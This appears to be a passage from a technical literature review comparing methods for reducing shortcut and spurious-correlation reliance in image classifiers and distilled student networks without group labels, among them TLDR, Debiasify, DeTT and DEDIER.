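Several methods try to avoid group labels by using other information about the shortcut. *TLDR* (Park, Jeong and Moon, 2023) retrains an image classifier's last layer on text instead of group-balanced images. This could allow direct retraining when nobody has labelled the backgrounds, although someone still has to know which feature is misleading to write or generate suitable text.

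Explanation matching needs a teacher that doesn't rely on the shortcut. *Training with Explanations Alone* (2024), apparently a later version of Bassi and colleagues' paper, describes training such a teacher on images with the background removed. The student receives the original images and learns to match the teacher's heatmaps. The developer still needs to separate each object from its background, which may take more work than assigning a group label.

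*Debiasify Self Distillation for Unsupervised Bias Mitigation* (2025) looks for the groups automatically. It clusters each class's images by their features in a shallow layer, then trains the network to give the clusters similar representations. Like DEDIER, it assumes that early layers reveal misleading features. But the network distils knowledge from its own deeper layers, so the method does not produce a smaller student, and the paper does not show that it can repair the losses from compression.

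Liu and colleagues' remedy for weak-to-strong generalization also avoids group labels, but it selects examples on which the student is confident. DeTT and DEDIER instead give more weight to errors, because their robust teachers are usually right about examples that conflict with the spurious correlation. With an ordinary teacher, the same reweighting could make the student copy the teacher's mistakes more closely.

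Reweighting also needs training examples that conflict with the shortcut. In the experiment by Chormai and colleagues where every training image had a matching digit, a model could classify the whole training set correctly by reading only the digit. DeTT would then find no errors caused by the shortcut, and DEDIER's early classifier would leave the weights at 1, so neither method could have helped the students in that experiment. Chormai and colleagues recommend selecting or generating data without the spurious correlation, aligning the student more closely with the teacher, and choosing both networks carefully.
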